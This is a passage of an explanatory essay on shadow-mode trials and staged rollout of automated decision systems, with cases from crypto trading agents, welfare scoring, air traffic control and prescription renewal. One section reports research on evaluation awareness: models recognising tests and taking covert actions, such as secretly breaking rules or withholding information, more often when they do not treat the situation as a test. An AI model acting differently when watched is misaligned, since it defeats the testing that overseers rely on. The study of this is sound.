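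Part of the reversal came from the market. Bitcoin fell 7.6% in 2025 and rose 30% during the paper trading. Only two of the six newly profitable methods beat buying and holding Bitcoin. Traders call the part of a return that comes from the market's movement *beta* and the rest *alpha*, and the two are easy to confuse in a short test in a rising market.

On 24 August, the researchers allocated real money to the four methods with the highest alpha in paper trading up to then. They also calculated the backtest and paper results for the four weeks of live trading.

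| Method | Backtest | Paper trading | Real money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, a language model asked directly what to trade | +6.2% | +10.1% | +3.7% |
| LSTM, a price-prediction model | −2.3% | −0.5% | −0.3% |
| XGBoost, a price-prediction model | −3.6% | +0.3% | −0.8% |
| TRA, a price-prediction model | −9.2% | −10.8% | −14.7% |

Bitcoin gained 11.6% over those weeks, so all four did worse than holding it. They had led the paper trading a few weeks earlier, but leads gained by luck often don't last.

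Qwen came first and TRA last in the backtest, paper trading and real trading. Paper trading predicted total return only slightly better than the backtest did, with an average error of 2.9 percentage points against 3.2. Its average error on alpha was about half the backtest's. For Qwen, however, the backtest's total return was closer to the real one than the paper return was. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so Qwen may have chosen different trades in the paper and real runs, and the cost of real trading may not explain the whole difference between their returns.

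For the same four methods, the gap between the intended and actual price was about six times as large with real money as on paper, while the delay hardly changed (47 seconds against 39). The simulated exchange evidently filled orders at unrealistically good prices. The paper gives the average live price gap as 1.86% in its text but as 1.86 parts per thousand (0.186%) in its table. The smaller figure is more plausible for heavily traded currencies, though it is still nearly twice the exchange's fee of 0.10%. Four methods over four weeks are enough to show that a gap exists, but they give only a rough idea of its size.

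In October 2025 the start-up Nof1 gave six leading language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies in a public contest called Alpha Arena. Less than two weeks in, the Chinese model DeepSeek had more than doubled its money and Qwen was up 108%, according to bb.lv's *Интеллектуальное искусство* (2025), which suggested that DeepSeek's origins in a hedge fund might explain its success. HeadTopics' *GPT-5 และ Gemini พ่ายแพ้ในการแข่งขัน Alpha Arena ของ Nof1 บน Hyperliquid* reports that by the end, in early November, Qwen led, DeepSeek had lost most of its advantage, and the four American models had all lost money. DeepSeek's early gains did not last long enough to support the hedge-fund explanation.

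Nof1 later ran four two-week contests in American technology shares, with eight models in each. Business Standard reports that only six of the 32 results were profitable and that the models lost about a third of the money overall. They also behaved very differently under identical instructions. In one contest, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418.

The blog Flat Circle followed 11 such contests. In every contest, at least one model made money, but the median model did so in only two. If each of eight models had a 40% chance of ending in profit by luck, at least one would do so 98% of the time, so a contest's winner is poor evidence that any model can trade. Jim Moran, who writes the blog, considers most of the contests too short and noisy for firm conclusions. He also thinks the same agents would do better inside a hedge fund, with private research and better execution, which public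 contests can't test.

Longer and larger trials on live data have not found a clear winner either. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) ran 21 language models for 50 days on American shares and prediction markets. Models that people rated highly in chatbot comparisons did not trade better. *When Agents Trade* (2025) describes a continuing test of several agent designs, each run with several language models, to separate the effect of the design from that of the model.

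The largest record so far, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), covers 3,505 accounts that ordinary users funded with their own money in February and March 2026. Each account had its own agent, which traded 12 novelty cryptocurrencies for 21 days. A successor system ran from June to August, mostly with $10,000 paper accounts trading at live prices. Neither group of agents showed any ability to predict which way prices would move, and the second group lost money and trailed the benchmark for ordinary investors.

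Those 3,505 accounts are much weaker evidence than 3,505 independent trials, because all the agents ran on the same Qwen model and traded the same 12 currencies over the same three weeks. When many copies of one model trade in a small market, they are likely to buy and sell at the same moments, and together they can move prices that a single agent's trades would not. A paper trial of one agent or a live trial with $10,000 would miss that effect.

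## When people, adversaries and the system itself respond

A trader's order can move a price, and customers can learn how a refund desk decides claims. If the program starts paying every claim under £50 without a check, some customers will notice and send in claims for £49. Nobody does this during a shadow run, because the program's decisions never reach a customer. The trial records how people behave under the staff's rule, so it can't show the shop how they will behave once the program decides.

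Economists call a version of this problem Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models the case in which developers train on clean data and people manipulate the inputs later. In that case, a longer shadow run only supplies more clean data.

Fraudsters also undermine the earlier bounds on rare failures, which assume that live cases will resemble the trial's. Suppose the program refunds ten times the price on one in every thousand foreign-currency orders. A trial of 10,000 requests that includes about 100 foreign-currency orders has a 90% chance of showing no failure. Anyone who later finds out what triggers the fault can trigger it every day and tell others how.

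### Publishing a rule

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats the problem as a three-step game. Its opening example is a school that admits children partly on the number of books in their homes, because studies have linked that number to success at school. Parents who learn of this can buy books that no one reads.

1. The institution publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people.
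2. Each person sees the rule and may change their characteristics from x to x′, at a cost c(x, x′).
3. The institution applies its rule to x′, and its decision counts as correct if it was right for the original x.

A person makes the change if acceptance is worth more to them than the change costs, so the institution does best with a rule that allows for such changes. Suppose the school wants families with at least 100 books, a place is worth £300 to every family, and books cost £5 each. (The figures are invented.) With a published cut-off of 100, every family with more than 40 books buys the rest and gets in. With a cut-off of 159, a family with 100 books buys 59 more for £295, but a family with 99 would have to spend the full £300 and doesn't. The school then admits the right families, though many of them have bought books only to qualify.

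The correction works only if every family has the same budget. If a family with 40 books would spend £600, it gets in, while a family with 100 books and only £200 to spend does not. A shadow run would also mislead the school, because nobody buys books for a trial. A cut-off of 100 would look perfect, and 159 would look much too strict.

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the system only a little and the method's assumptions about how hard gaming would be were wrong. The reviews were real, but the researchers modelled the spammers' responses.

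### When retraining settles down

Data can also depend on the decision rule when nobody is trying to game the rule. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges risky borrowers higher interest, which makes them more likely to default. In the paper, D(θ) denotes the cases that arise when a model with settings θ makes the decisions. Ordinary training looks for the θ that minimizes error on fixed data, but here changing θ also changes the data.

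Suppose a bank charges everyone in a group the same interest rate, and 4% default. The candidate would charge more when it forecasts more defaults:

actual default rate = 4% + ε × forecast

In shadow mode every borrower still pays the flat rate, so the candidate model's forecast that 4% will default looks perfect. After launch, the bank uses that forecast to set a higher interest rate. If the higher rate increases defaults by half (ε = 0.5), 6% of borrowers default. The bank then retrains the model on the 6% figure and raises the rate again.

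| Forecast | Weak response (ε = 0.5) | Strong response (ε = 1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| From the shadow run | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| After one retraining | 6.0% | 8.4% |
| After two | 7.0% | 13.2% |
| After three | 7.5% | 18.6% |
| After four | 7.75% | 24.4% |

With the weak response, the forecast settles at 4% / (1 − 0.5), or 8%. This is a *stable point*, where retraining the model on the data it produces would not change it. Each round multiplies the change in the forecast by ε, so the changes shrink only if ε is below 1. With the strong response, the changes grow until the bank forecasts certain default.

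Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version. Retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

Here ε limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the model's settings. β limits how quickly the slope of the error measure can change as the settings or the data change, and γ is the minimum curvature of the error measure, which ensures that one setting is clearly best. With squared error, as in the bank's case, β and γ are equal and the limit is 1. When the condition fails, repeated retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, any forecast of a half or more makes the outcome 0 and any lower forecast makes it 1, so the retrained model alternates between forecasting 0 and 1.

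*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) points out that Hardt's model requires knowing what people want and how hard it is for them to change, while performative prediction assumes only that similar models lead to similar data. Later researchers have looked for ways to reach a stable model faster. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, describes a method that retrains on the results of several earlier rounds instead of only the latest.

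A model can be stable without being good. At 8% the bank's forecast is right, but twice as many borrowers default as under the flat rate. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining converges to the model with the largest live error.

The bank can't estimate ε from a shadow run, because only one rule is in force. It could charge a random group of borrowers the candidate's rates and compare their defaults with those of the other borrowers. If 6% of that group default and 4% of the others do, ε is 0.5, and the bank can predict the 8% before launching the candidate. It would need about 1,900 loans in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 6% and 4%.

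### Welfare scores in Colombia

In the 1990s the Colombian government began scoring families from 0 (poorest) to 100 through door-to-door interviews. Urban families who scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, analysed the records of about 18 million people interviewed between 1994 and 2003.

The government gave municipal officials the scoring formula some time after July 1997. From 1998, far fewer people scored just above 47 than just below it, and the gap grew over the following years. A 1993 pilot survey had asked almost the same questions when nothing depended on the answers, much like a shadow run. Scores calculated from it showed no such gap, nor did scores from national surveys in 1997 and 2003. A recession or a quirk of the formula is therefore an unlikely explanation.

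Much of the manipulation seems to have come from inside the system. In most cases the recorded answers produced the recorded score, so whoever cheated had mostly changed the answers rather than the score. One municipality recorded about 45,000 interviews in one day, all with a score of 31 and the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions. Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers, 97% of whom scored below the cut-off.

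Camacho and Conover roughly estimated that about three million people had their scores changed, at a cost of around 7% of the health and social security budget. The journal version of their paper (2011) also reports that the drop at a score of 47 was larger where elections for mayor were closer, which suggests that officials were trading eligibility for votes. A trial of the formula that focused on applicants would have missed this, because the officials running the interviews had as much reason to respond as the families did.

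### Paying people to game a rule in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight measured the response directly in a four-stage experiment, reported in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020). They gave 1,557 people in Nairobi a smartphone app that recorded their phone use, much as Kenyan lending apps do.

1. For some weeks nobody earned anything for particular behaviour, and the researchers trained rules to predict characteristics such as income.
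2. They paid people at random for single behaviours, such as 3 shillings for each text sent, to learn how hard each one was to fake. Outgoing texts were easy and incoming calls harder.
3. They trained a second, *robust* rule to minimise the error after people had responded. It gave outgoing texts about a quarter of the weight that the standard rule did.
4. They offered up to 1,000 shillings to people whom the app classified as, for example, high earners. Chance decided which rule applied and whether participants could see it.

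The table gives the typical error in the weekly payment, which averaged about $3.

| Conditions | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reward at stake | $3.70 | $3.75 |
| Reward, with the rule secret | $4.00 | $3.80 |
| Reward, with the rule published | $4.93 | $4.31 |

The first row shows what a shadow run would have measured. It understates the error of the published standard rule by a quarter and ranks the two rules in the wrong order. But the gap between the rules in that row is just five cents, and each live figure comes from only 216 to 252 weekly results. For income alone, the standard rule's error was lower when the rule was secret ($3.24) than when no reward was at stake ($3.55), but the secret-rule figure comes from only 85 weekly results. High earners make more calls and send fewer texts than other people. Participants who had to guess the rule tended to do the opposite,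 though their responses varied a great deal.

*Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023), a later version of the paper, puts the loss from publishing a rule at 17% for standard rules and 6% for robust ones. The earlier version's figures imply 23% and 13%. The size of the loss is therefore uncertain, but robust rules lose less in both versions. The 2023 paper also reports that several digital lenders restricted lending after borrowers learned what raised their credit limits.

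### Gaming and real improvement

Some responses are welcome. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) studies rules that lead people to change the outcome as well as the inputs, as when a student prepares for a test and learns something. Suppose a bank announces that it favours applicants with low credit-card balances, and 500 of the 1,000 applicants with high balances lower theirs. (The figures are invented.)

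| | Defaults among low balances | All defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 110 of 2,000 |
| They move the debt where the bank can't see it | 70 of 1,500 (4.7%) | 110 of 2,000 |
| They pay the debt off and become safer | 45 of 1,500 (3.0%) | 85 of 2,000 |

In both cases the applications change in the same way, so a monitor that tracked only the inputs would raise the same alarm. The bank has to wait and see who defaults before it can distinguish the two cases. It could use only inputs that cause repayment, which would give people a reason to make changes that help them repay, but Björkegren and colleagues note that this can make predictions less accurate. A shadow run can show that people with low balances are more likely to repay, but not whether lowering a balance makes anyone more likely to repay.

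### An AI model that can recognise a test

A payroll program calculates the same pay whether or not anyone will receive it, but an AI model may behave differently when an input looks like a test. Its training data include a great deal about how people test AI. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use *evaluation awareness* or *test awareness*.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models records of tests and of real use and asked which were which. The best models did far better than chance, though not as well as people. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The models took far fewer covert actions in later tests,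 but their written reasoning also mentioned being tested more often. The less the researchers led the models to treat the situation as a test in their reasoning, the more covert actions the models took, so part of the measured improvement may not carry over to real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable.

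If a model behaves better when it recognises a trial, fewer of the cases in a shadow run are evidence about live use. Suppose it recognises the trial in 60% of cases and never misbehaves in those. After 10,000 cases without a serious failure, only the other 4,000 are evidence about live use, so the upper bound on the failure rate is two and a half times as high as if all 10,000 counted. If it recognises every case, the clean record is no evidence about live use. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since the model may have learned to be more careful with inputs that resemble the tests used in its training.

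A shadow run looks far more like live work than most tests do. The covert-action tests used scenarios that researchers had written, while the refund program would read complaints from real customers. If the program only has to approve or refuse a refund, there may be no sign that it is in a trial. An agent that takes several steps has more clues, such as a host name ending in "-shadow", a payment tool that returns a preview, or an order record that never changes after a refund. Engineers can remove some of these by giving the test tools the same names and replies as the real ones, but the agent could still notice that customers never answer its messages, because those messages are never sent.

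Once the agent handles a small share of requests live, the shop can check whether it behaves differently in shadow mode by randomly assigning similar requests to live or shadow handling and comparing the agent's first decisions. If the agent approves 85% in shadow mode and 90% live, and the gap is too large to be chance, it is reacting to something in the set-up.

### Preparing for the response before launch

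The shop can hire a *red team*, people who try to break the system on purpose. It might give ten of them the program's rules and pay £20 for every false claim the program accepts. The candidate can process these claims in shadow mode, as long as the shop keeps them out of the ordinary results. Similarly, Björkegren and colleagues held focus groups to find the easiest ways to fake phone behaviour, then taught those methods to the participants. They also asked 177 people, including researchers and survey workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to payment. The costs of faking implied by those predictions correlated at 0.75 with the measured ones, so even a survey can show which inputs are easiest to fake. A red team can prove that a weakness exists, but not how many customers will use it.

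Secrecy helps for a while, as it did in Kenya, but Hardt and colleagues warn that rules leak and that outsiders can learn them from the decisions. If the program pays every claim below a fixed limit, and that limit is somewhere under £1,000, a fraudster who halves the range with each attempt can find it to within about £1 in ten claims. The shop can slow this down by limiting the number of claims per customer and by sending a few small claims, chosen at random, for checking. Colombia kept the formula for its second census secret, but later research cited by Camacho and Conover still found individuals manipulating the census.

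A small live trial can measure responses that don't depend on other people knowing the rule, such as a borrower's response to a higher interest rate. It is much worse at measuring responses that spread by word of mouth. If the program decides 1% of refunds for a month, few customers will work out what it does, and staff will have barely begun to rely on it. The gap in Colombia's scores took years to reach its full size.

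Monitoring therefore has to continue after launch. The main difficulty is telling customers' responses to the program from ordinary change, a problem that *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses for data streams. If the shop leaves a random 5% of requests with the staff, a change in both groups probably has an outside cause, such as a product recall, while a change in the program's group alone suggests that the program caused it. This comparison becomes less reliable as customers learn the program's rule, because they can't tell who will handle their requests and will change what they send to both the staff and the program.

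The Colombian researchers' method doesn't need a second group. Each week, the shop can count the claims just below and just above each of the program's limits, for example from £45 to £50 and from £50 to £55. The counts from the shadow run are the baseline, because customers then had no reason to care which side of £50 their claims fell on.

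## Changing over a control room: air traffic control

An air traffic control centre can't close while it changes computer systems, because aircraft are in the air when one system stops and the next one starts. Its controllers also have to learn the new system while they still work on the old one. A trial has to test the new system together with the controllers who use it.

### Watching live traffic without controlling it

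European researchers test new air traffic tools under a common method, the European Operational Concept Validation Methodology (E-OCVM). ATC Network's *ATC Special Bulletin Series* (2022) dates it to 2005 and gives its purpose as getting more research ideas into operation. One of its techniques is the shadow-mode trial, in which controllers sit at new positions that receive live traffic data while others handle the aircraft from the existing positions. In a passive trial, the new system does not interfere or play an active part in managing traffic, according to *Single Remote Tower Validation Strategy*, a European plan that follows the method.

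Passive trials work well when the main question is what controllers can see. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European Union's partnership for air traffic research, describes a three-week trial of a remote tower, which shows controllers an airport on screens instead of through a window. Twelve Swedish controllers in Malmö followed all the traffic at Ängelholm airport, 100 kilometres away, in daylight, dawn, darkness and poor visibility.

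A passive trial can also test an alarm. *Results from SESAR Exercise at Hamburg Airport* describes one that warns controllers when they give an aircraft or vehicle a clearance that contradicts another. The researchers studied whether the alarm detected every type of conflict they had defined, how easy it was to use and how fast it reacted. Controllers seldom give contradictory clearances, but in shadow mode a tester can enter one on purpose because no pilot will receive it.

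A controller's decisions are much harder to test this way, because the aircraft follow someone else's instructions. In an invented example, two aircraft are at 35,000 feet, each flying 8 nautical miles a minute, and their paths will cross in ten minutes. The shadow controller would send the first aircraft up to 37,000 feet. The real controller leaves it where it is and turns the second by 20 degrees. Five minutes later, the first aircraft is 2,000 feet below where the shadow controller planned to have it, and the second is about 14 nautical miles from its planned position. Both differences are larger than the normal separation between aircraft at that height, which is 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, so the shadow controller's plan for the next few minutes is useless.

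The new system can go wrong for the same reason. If the shadow controller types in the climb, the system may base its collision warnings on an instruction that no pilot received. The shadow controller can keep the display accurate by entering only what the real controller says. The trial can then test the screens, the data and the speed of typing, but not the shadow controller's judgement. To test judgement, researchers can stop at the first disagreement, as in the refund agent's trial, or use a simulator in which the aircraft obey the shadow controller.

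Neither kind of passive trial fully tests workload, because a shadow controller doesn't have to talk to pilots, check that they have repeated an instruction correctly or worry about the consequences of a mistake.

### When the new position takes over

The other option is to let the new position act. At Riga Airport in early 2016, researchers tested tools for guiding aircraft on the ground, both in shadow mode and with live traffic. The SESAR Joint Undertaking reports that the ten-day exercise took 18 months to prepare. Graffica, a supplier, says two prototype positions received the airport's live surveillance data and flight plans and could also control its ground lights. Pilots follow those lights, so a fault in the prototype could have sent an aircraft the wrong way.

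The preparation is expensive partly because the safety work has to come first. A European funding call listed on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, specified shadow mode in upper airspace, followed by preparation for live trials and then the trials. Because live trials directly affect air traffic, the call required all the safety and security work for them.

These trials test whether an idea works, but a centre that adopts it still has to change over. ATC Network notes that validation did not explicitly cover the phases when industry builds a system and a centre deploys and operates it. ATC Network argues that AI tools will need checking throughout deployment and daily use to see whether they still perform as expected.

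### Taking over for a few hours at a time

The best-documented changeover is at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs 20 centres that control high-altitude traffic. In 2002 it hired Lockheed Martin to replace the centres' 40-year-old computer system, HOST, with ERAM (En Route Automation Modernization), at a cost of $2.1 billion.

A changeover of this kind has five steps. The session lengths below come from *Weaknesses in Program and Contract Management Contribute to ERAM Delays* (2012), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General.

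1. Engineers send the same radar and flight data to both systems and look for differences, much as a payroll team reconciles payslips.
2. Controllers handle real traffic on the new system for four to eight hours during the overnight shift on a weekday, then return to the old one.
3. They use the new system for 48 hours at a weekend.
4. They use it on weekdays too, and for longer periods, up to a week or two around the clock.
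5. They use it continuously and no longer plan to go back. The centre keeps the old system as a fallback until it trusts the new one.

From the second step onwards, the new system is no longer in shadow mode. The sessions are closer to a canary release, except that the new system controls traffic for a share of the hours instead of handling a share of the cases. Giving it 1% of the aircraft would be dangerous, because controllers have to keep every aircraft in a piece of airspace clear of all the others.

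Those hours are a biased sample because they are the quietest. On 14 April 2012 the FAA declared that ERAM had reached "initial operating capability" at its Houston centre. But because of faults found in testing, the centre could not use it in the daytime or at peak periods. The auditors concluded that this milestone gave managers a false sense of confidence, because it meant only that a centre was ready for very limited control of live traffic.

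Short sessions can also miss faults that build up. If a program leaks memory and crashes after 60 hours, neither a night shift nor a 48-hour weekend will reveal the problem. A fault of this kind caused ERAM to fail at the FAA's Washington centre in August 2015. The FAA traced the failure to a new tool that let controllers save their own display windows. Settings that controllers deleted stayed in memory until it was full.

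The old system is useful as a fallback only if its data are current, so the centre has to keep sending it each new route, altitude and transfer of control, even though nobody is looking at its screens. If the updates stop, the old system's radar may still show where each aircraft is, but the flight details beside it will soon be out of date. Controllers who switched back would have to correct those details while handling traffic, probably just after a failure had already delayed them.

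### What the first ERAM sites found

The FAA planned to switch all 20 centres to ERAM in just over a year, finishing by December 2010. It accepted the software after tests at its Technical Center, which could not reproduce conditions at a working centre. Testers had not fully checked how ERAM processed data from radars, from other computer systems or across several sectors (the blocks of airspace divided among controllers). The FAA also did not require a thorough test with live traffic and working controllers. After accepting the software, the agency had to pay to correct any new faults.

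Salt Lake City began using ERAM continuously in October 2010, and Seattle in December. Both had critical failures before the end of the year, and Seattle went back to HOST while it waited for an emergency correction. In early 2011 an independent FAA team listed 17 hazards and judged ERAM "not operationally ready for national deployment". The agency declared it ready anyway, but postponed ERAM at the next sites. The FAA and the controllers' union later agreed on a list of 117 issues to deal with first.

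In November 2011 Salt Lake City had another critical failure, and its controllers spent several hours on the legacy backup. While testing the emergency fix, engineers found a different critical fault that had been in the software for at least a year. A year of live use at two centres had not exposed it, and it could have caused failures at centres that were preparing to start using the system.

The DOT Office of Inspector General describes the main faults. A longer passive run on live data might have caught most of them. The right-hand column is a judgement based on how each fault arises, and the auditors did not test it.

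| Fault in live use | Could a passive run have shown it? |
|---|---|
| ERAM attached flight data to the wrong aircraft | Probably, because the fault depends mainly on incoming data |
| ERAM displayed an aircraft that did not exist and gave a false collision warning | Probably, for the same reason |
| Transfers of aircraft between controllers or centres went wrong | Only in part, because the next controller has to accept the aircraft |
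| Both of ERAM's processing channels failed together | Only if the run was long and carried a full workload |
| Controllers were distracted by temporary fixes | No, because shadow controllers have no aircraft to keep apart |

When ERAM attached data to the wrong aircraft, controllers had to retype the flight information as a temporary fix, which took attention away from other traffic and risked typing errors.

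ERAM's two channels were identical, one backing up the other. This protected against a broken computer but much less against a software fault, which both would share. In live use both channels sometimes failed at once, and sometimes one brought down the other. Each failure caused a brief loss of air traffic control. The FAA also had a separate backup with different hardware and software, called EBUS, which it planned to remove once ERAM was fully working. Many controllers and technicians objected, and the FAA modified EBUS so that it could stay after HOST was removed.

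By September 2012 the programme was 44 months behind schedule. The FAA had added $330 million to its budget, and the auditors warned that the overrun could pass $500 million. Keeping HOST running was a small part of this. It cost an average of $1.4 million a month in late 2010 and early 2011, so 44 extra months at that rate would come to about $62 million. In the first half of 2011 the FAA spent nearly $16 million a month on correcting ERAM. Without HOST as a fallback, Seattle would have had no full system to return to in 2010.

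Progress was faster after that. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Has Made Progress Fielding ERAM* (2013) counted 16 centres using the system, 11 of them full-time. The FAA planned to remove HOST everywhere by August 2014, but it had still to reach the busiest centres, such as New York, and expected to find new faults there. Controllers working as experts on the project thought the FAA was rushing to meet its schedule before solving each site's particular problems.

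### Enough people for two systems

Running two systems takes extra controllers and technicians, and experienced ones are hard to find at short notice. Suppose a centre wants to shadow five sectors for eight hours a day, and a controller can spend six hours of a shift at the screen. It needs about seven extra controllers a day, or 140 shifts over twenty working days. Training takes far more. If the centre has 300 controllers and each needs ten days on the new system, that is 3,000 shifts, and somebody has to cover the old system during all of them. (The figures are invented.)

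At the first ERAM sites, the FAA used live sessions to find faults as well as train people. The auditors called this extremely labour-intensive and found it had damaged staff's confidence in the system. The programme office had not made clear that the first version would be immature and that controllers would be expected to help test it.

Budget cuts in 2013 made matters worse. The FAA expected unpaid leave and less overtime to limit the time controllers could spend on ERAM, and the programme office intended to stop helping centres move from part-time to full-time use. The five centres using ERAM part-time therefore faced a longer period of switching between two systems, which is probably the most awkward stage.

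A controller who works on ERAM at night and HOST the next day can press a key that is correct only on the other system. The auditors found that the FAA had not told controllers how differently ERAM would look and work, so many of them expected it to behave like HOST. A centre can reduce the risk by switching the whole room at a quiet time, turning off or covering the screens that nobody should use, and displaying the name of the operational system at each position. In a passive trial, the shadow controller's radio should be able to receive but not transmit.

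Controllers also lose skill on the old system as they use it less, which makes it a weaker fallback. When Seattle returned to HOST in 2010, its controllers had been using it until very recently. After a year or two of using only the new system, some controllers will be out of practice, and recent recruits may never have used the old one. Controllers can practise on a simulator, but that takes them off the new system. A centre should decide in advance how long the old system counts as a fallback, and have another backup ready when that time runs out.

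HOST's experienced technicians were also retiring, so the FAA had to extend training on a system it was about to scrap, and it struggled to find qualified instructors.

### The next American changeover

The FAA is now attempting a larger replacement. It promises new radar, software, hardware and telecommunications by the end of 2028 in its *Brand New Air Traffic Control System (BNATCS) Fact Sheet*. In December 2025 the agency chose Peraton to manage the work, with $12.5 billion available immediately, according to AIN (2025). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported in April that transport officials were still lobbying Congress for another $20 billion.

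Some of this equipment is easy to run in parallel. Peraton's first tasks include replacing copper lines, and an engineer can send the same data down the old and new lines and check that both deliver it intact and on time, without involving controllers. The software that controllers use to separate aircraft is much harder to change, and replacing it could take years, as ERAM did. Almost three years after Salt Lake City began using ERAM continuously, only 11 of the 20 centres were using it full-time. As of October 2026, the FAA has 27 months until its deadline.

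The new contract penalises Peraton for missed deadlines and poor performance. The deadline penalty gives the company a reason to keep live sessions short, so the performance penalty would have to cover faults that appear only after a centre has switched. Under the ERAM contract, the FAA paid Lockheed Martin more than $150 million in cost incentives despite the delays and software problems.

Staffing may be the tighter limit. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reports shortages of controllers at critical facilities. During the US government shutdown in autumn 2025, controllers' absences reportedly led to reduced flight schedules, delays and cancellations. A centre that struggles to fill its normal shifts will find it hard to spare people for training and shadow sessions. Other countries have shortages too, but they can share some of the work. Airport Technology describes a European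 project in which Slovenian controllers ran shadow operations in their own airspace, as part of a plan to let one data centre serve control rooms in several places. This could reduce the number of technicians each country needs for a changeover, although each control room would still have to train its own controllers.

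## Handing over authority in steps

A refund desk can hand over gradually, giving its program one request in twenty at first and leaving the rest with the staff. This limits the damage a bad program can do, and each step gives the shop evidence that it could not get from the shadow run. An air traffic centre has to switch a whole room to its new system at once.

### Before the program leaves shadow mode

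While the program still has no authority, the shop should write down its exit criteria, such as errors that cost less than the staff's, a known cause for every common type of disagreement, and no serious failure over a number of cases fixed in advance. It should also write down a forecast of the live results, because a manager without one can find reasons to accept almost any outcome.

Most of the forecast comes from the shadow log and the lottery among disputed requests. In 10,000 requests, the program would have paid an estimated 508 false claims, compared with 400 for the staff. It would have refused 1,500 requests, compared with 2,000 for the staff. If one refused customer in four complains, the shop should expect 375 complaints instead of 500. The forecast should list as an assumption that customers will complain about a program's refusals as often as about a person's, because the shadow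 run can't test this.

The program then gains authority in four steps.

| Step | Who decides | What the step newly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Staff, after seeing the program's answer | How staff use the answer, and how long a request then takes |
| Action with approval | The program prepares each refund and a person approves it | Whether its payments and messages work, and what reviewers correct |
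| A bounded class of reversible cases | The program alone, within that class | How customers respond, and how its own decisions turn out |
| Wider authority | The program alone, on more kinds of request | Effects of scale, such as customers learning the rule and staff losing practice |

An action is reversible if somebody can undo it before it does harm. If the shop's payments leave at six each evening, staff can cancel a bad refund until then. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil, 2026) contrasts an AI agent that saves changes to a code repository, which can usually be undone, with one that sends control commands to a chemical plant, which cannot.

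### Why approval rates flatter a program

In the second step, reviewers see the program's answer before they give their own. People tend to accept what a machine shows them (*automation bias*), so they approve some answers they would not have chosen themselves.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, measured the effect on 259 American clinicians. Each treated nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes that can occur together. They worked on the first three without AI. In the other six, an AI model scored the likelihood of each cause, and the researchers had picked three of those six because the model was wrong about at least one cause. A random half of the clinicians saw every score. For the rest, the researchers replaced the misleading scores with a message that the model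 was deferring to them.

The table covers only the causes where the researchers had marked the model's score as harmful. About nine in ten of those scores were wrong.

| What the clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Treated a condition the patient did not have | Left a condition untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The misleading score | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A message that the model was deferring | 55% | 41% | 42% |

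Reading each case before seeing the scores did not protect the clinicians. The experiment used an online survey, so doctors with real patients might check more carefully. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the decline.

The last row matters for the third step, in which the program passes its hard cases to a person. An organization that calculates the combined result from its shadow log assumes that staff will decide those cases as well as they did before. But when the clinicians knew that the model had declined to answer, they left more conditions untreated than they had without AI. The increase was 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and 2 points among the others, although the study was too small to compare the two groups reliably.

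A short calculation shows how misleading an approval rate can be. Let w be the share of the program's proposals that are wrong, c the share of wrong proposals that reviewers stop, and f the share of correct proposals that they stop.

approval rate = (1 − w) × (1 − f) + w × (1 − c)

Suppose the program is wrong on 7.4% of requests, as the adjudicators estimated, and reviewers stop 30% of the wrong proposals and 1% of the right ones. They approve 96.9% of all proposals, although only 92.6% are right. If the program's error rate doubled to 14.8%, the approval rate would fall only to 94.7%, a change that a manager watching that figure would hardly notice.

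The shop can measure c by planting errors. It mixes 40 wrong proposals into the queue, blocks their payment, and counts how many the reviewers stop. If they stop 12, c is 30%, and the shop can turn the formula round:

w = (share of proposals stopped − f) / (c − f) = (3.15% − 1%) / (30% − 1%), or about 7.4%

With only 40 planted errors, the true figure could be anywhere from about 5% to 13%, and the method fails if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. As another check, a second member of staff can decide a random sample of requests without seeing the program's answer, as in the shadow run. Review times also help. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) lists very short reviews as a warning sign of automation bias.

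### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah is taking an AI system through these steps publicly. Around the turn of 2026, the state let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The system can renew 190 common medicines that a clinician has already prescribed, but no painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder or injections. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. After that, the system handles the class alone, except for cases it escalates.

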